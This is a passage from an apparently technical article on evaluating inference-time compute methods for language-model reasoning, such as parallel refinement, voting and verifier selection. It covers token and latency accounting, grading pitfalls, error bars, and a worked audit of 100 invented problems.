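Madaan and colleagues report both total tokens and the tokens on the path that leads to the final answer. With a total of 442,000 tokens per problem, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 90.4% on AIME 2024 by revising one solution 17 times and 90.6% with the parallel procedure, Parallel-Distill-Refine. Each score averages 16 answers to each of 30 problems, so the two differ by one answer out of 480. The path had only 172,000 tokens in the parallel procedure, compared with all 442,000 when the model revised one solution. The parallel procedure's real wait may be somewhat longer than the 172,000 tokens suggest, because a summary has to wait for the slowest draft, whether or not that draft is on the path.

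Across all the settings tested with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the parallel version was the most accurate for a given path length, while one-at-a-time refinement was the most accurate for a given amount of total compute. The better method for this model therefore depends on whether time or money is scarcer. For o3-mini, the parallel version was best on both measures.

Their comparison matches methods by path length, which can leave much of the compute uncounted. With 49,000 tokens on the path, o3-mini scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 with the parallel version, about 5 points more than with one-at-a-time refinement and 10 more than with one long attempt. But the parallel version also wrote many drafts that don't count towards the 49,000. A vote over several long attempts could use the same number of extra tokens without adding much to the wait, so it would be a fairer baseline than one long attempt.

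Token counts also depend on whether they include input tokens. In Farmanfarmaian's all-wrong sets, reading four candidates and answering took about 18,700 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens, while a fresh solve took 200 input and 8,300 output. The first approach used 2.4 times as many tokens in total. But in a separate timing test on the same kind of chip, it took a median of 13.9 seconds, compared with 55.8 for the fresh solve, because a model processes input much faster than it generates output. Neither figure includes writing the four candidates. It's safest to report input, output and measured time separately.

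A procedure's compute limit is also a poor measure of how much compute it uses. When Dip and colleagues doubled the token limit on GSM8K, average use fell slightly, from 1,180 tokens to 1,157, because fewer attempts reached the limit and needed another call to produce an answer.

If a stronger model is available, the comparison should include a single attempt by that model at the same price. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems in one attempt each, at about 10 cents per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 50 by voting over three attempts, at 14 cents per problem, and 52 by judging them, at 18 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half as much, both methods cost less than Opus but were less accurate.

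### Three errors in measurement

If a procedure returns the first program that passes a set of tests, grading it with the same tests counts every wrong program it returns as a success. In the two-difficulty model of HumanEval+ that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, up to ten attempts produce a correct program for 71% of problems and a wrong program that passes the selection tests for 28%. Grading with those tests would give a score of 99%. It would also raise the score for a single attempt from 56% to 67%, so the gain from resampling would appear to be 32 percentage points instead of 15. The grader has to be stricter than the verifier, as with the hidden tests that Stroebl and colleagues used.

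A program usually extracts the answer from each response, and if it takes the first answer instead of the last, it can mark a correct solution wrong. For example, a solution to the jacket problem (80 euros, down 25%, then up 25%) might give the reduced price as 60 before ending with the correct answer, 75. Farmanfarmaian originally scored first answers. To check the effect, he generated 1,416 new responses and scored each one by its first answer and by its last.

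One of his comparisons measured how much it helps the model to see candidates' reasoning as well as their final answers. The model read either complete candidates or only their final answers, in sets with at least two correct candidates. Seeing the reasoning added 16 points when the program scored the first answer in each response, but less than 1 point when it scored the last. The first-answer rule had marked 24 responses wrong in the answers-only condition because it picked up an intermediate value, although each response ended with the correct answer. The comparison was unfair even though both conditions were scored by the same rule, because the rule made more mistakes in one than in the other. The result of comparing reading candidates with solving the problem afresh held under both rules.

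**Treating several samples of one problem as independent.** For a share $s$ of right answers to $n$ independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

If a model answers 100 problems eight times each and gets half the answers right, treating all 800 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±3.5 points. That is too narrow, because answers to the same problem tend to agree, as do a verifier's verdicts on them. The correct method is to average the scores for each problem and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives a margin of ±6.3 points.

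More samples per problem barely reduce this margin. Even with unlimited samples it would be ±5.7, because the result would still depend on which 100 problems were in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this part "data noise". It calls the part that comes from random sampling "prediction noise", which is the only part that rerunning the model reduces.

Comparing two methods on the same questions helps more, because both tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, and this shared variation cancels out. Mirzaei's measurements still imply a margin of about ±3 to ±8 points for a paired comparison on 100 questions.

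### Whether every part of the procedure ran

A score can also mislead when part of the procedure never runs. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, in which a model retries only if it marks its answer wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model marked every answer correct, so it never retried. Reflexion seemed to do well for the compute it used, but its score was that of a single attempt. When Mirzaei forced the retries, accuracy fell below that of voting with the same compute.

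His own scoring program had a similar fault. It stored best-of-N's eight candidates in the same format as votes, so it graded best-of-N as majority voting. He noticed only because the two methods' scores matched to the decimal place.

Missing outputs can also bias a comparison. In an early run, the server rejected some of Mirzaei's best-of-N prompts because they were too long. The remaining questions had shorter solutions and were much easier. On one benchmark, single-attempt accuracy was 67.9% on those questions, compared with 47.3% on the full set.

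In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, the judge often failed to name any candidate. Submitting the first non-empty program in those cases raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 437, with no extra model calls. The average score went from 8.6 points below that of a single attempt to 3.6 points above it. This fallback rule would help GLM-5, which wrote a correct program for 88 of 100 problems but submitted only 55, having made no choice in 27 of the 33 lost cases. Qwen3-Next needs better judgement instead, because it lost eight of the 38 mathematics problems for which it had a correct candidate, each time by choosing a wrong one.

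### An audit of 100 problems

In this invented example of the procedure, a model writes eight solutions to each of 100 problems, and a verifier scores them all. The model then revises the highest-scoring solution once. Each solution or revision averages 5,000 output tokens, and each verifier check averages 2,500.

| Method | Problems solved | Total tokens per problem | Tokens on the longest path |
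|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (average of the eight) | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Majority vote | 64 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Verifier's choice | 62 | 60,000 | 7,500 |
| Verifier's choice, refined once | 66 | 65,000 | 12,500 |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 80 | – | – |

Refinement produced nine recoveries and five regressions, which accounts for the rise from 62 to 66.

The headroom between one attempt and coverage is 30 problems. The verifier recovered

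$$\frac{62-50}{80-50} = 40\%$$

of it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same measure to locate a bottleneck: when the headroom is large and a selector recovers little of it, selection is the problem, and when it recovers most of it, the model needs better candidates.

The verifier was not worth the compute it used. It chose better than chance, but the vote recovered 47% of the headroom from the same candidates without any checks. The 20,000 tokens used for checks could also have produced four more votes. Before dropping the verifier, the evaluator should try weighting the vote by its existing scores, which takes no further model calls.

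Selection is the step to improve first. The verifier's choice was wrong on 38 problems. On 20 of them no candidate was correct, and on the other 18 the verifier passed over a correct one. Better selection could recover those 18 without any new solutions, while drawing more candidates would help less than the count of 20 suggests. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, eight more attempts have only a 34% chance of producing a correct solution, and the verifier would then have to pick it from 16 candidates. Preventing all the regressions would save only five problems.

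It is still unclear whether refinement beats simpler uses of the same compute. At 65,000 tokens, the evaluator should compare it with a vote over 13 attempts, which this audit didn't include. The evaluator should also test one longer attempt with a comparable budget, and a fresh solve in place of each revision, since some of the nine recoveries might have happened without the draft. Another useful check is to count how many of the nine problems already had a correct solution among the eight candidates, because better selection could have solved those without a revision.

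Some of these differences are too small to establish with 100 problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars tend to be too narrow on benchmarks this small, so an exact test is safer. A sign test looks only at problems that one method solved and the other didn't. If the methods were equally good, each such problem would be like a coin toss. Fourteen tosses split 9 to 5 or more unevenly 42% of the time, so the four-point gain from refinement could easily be chance.

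The two-point differences between the vote and either version of the procedure are even less informative. The evidence for such a gap would be strongest if the better method solved two problems that the other missed, and missed none that the other solved. But when two equally accurate methods differ on only two problems, the same method gets both right half the time by chance.

The verifier's 12-point gain over a single attempt is probably real. If the first candidate also solved 50 problems, the gain is significant at the 5% level as long as the verifier's choice failed on at most nine of them.

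If refinement kept producing recoveries and regressions at the same rates, the evaluator would need about 680 problems for an 80% chance of showing that refinement helps. Drawing more samples for the same 100 problems would not substitute for adding problems.
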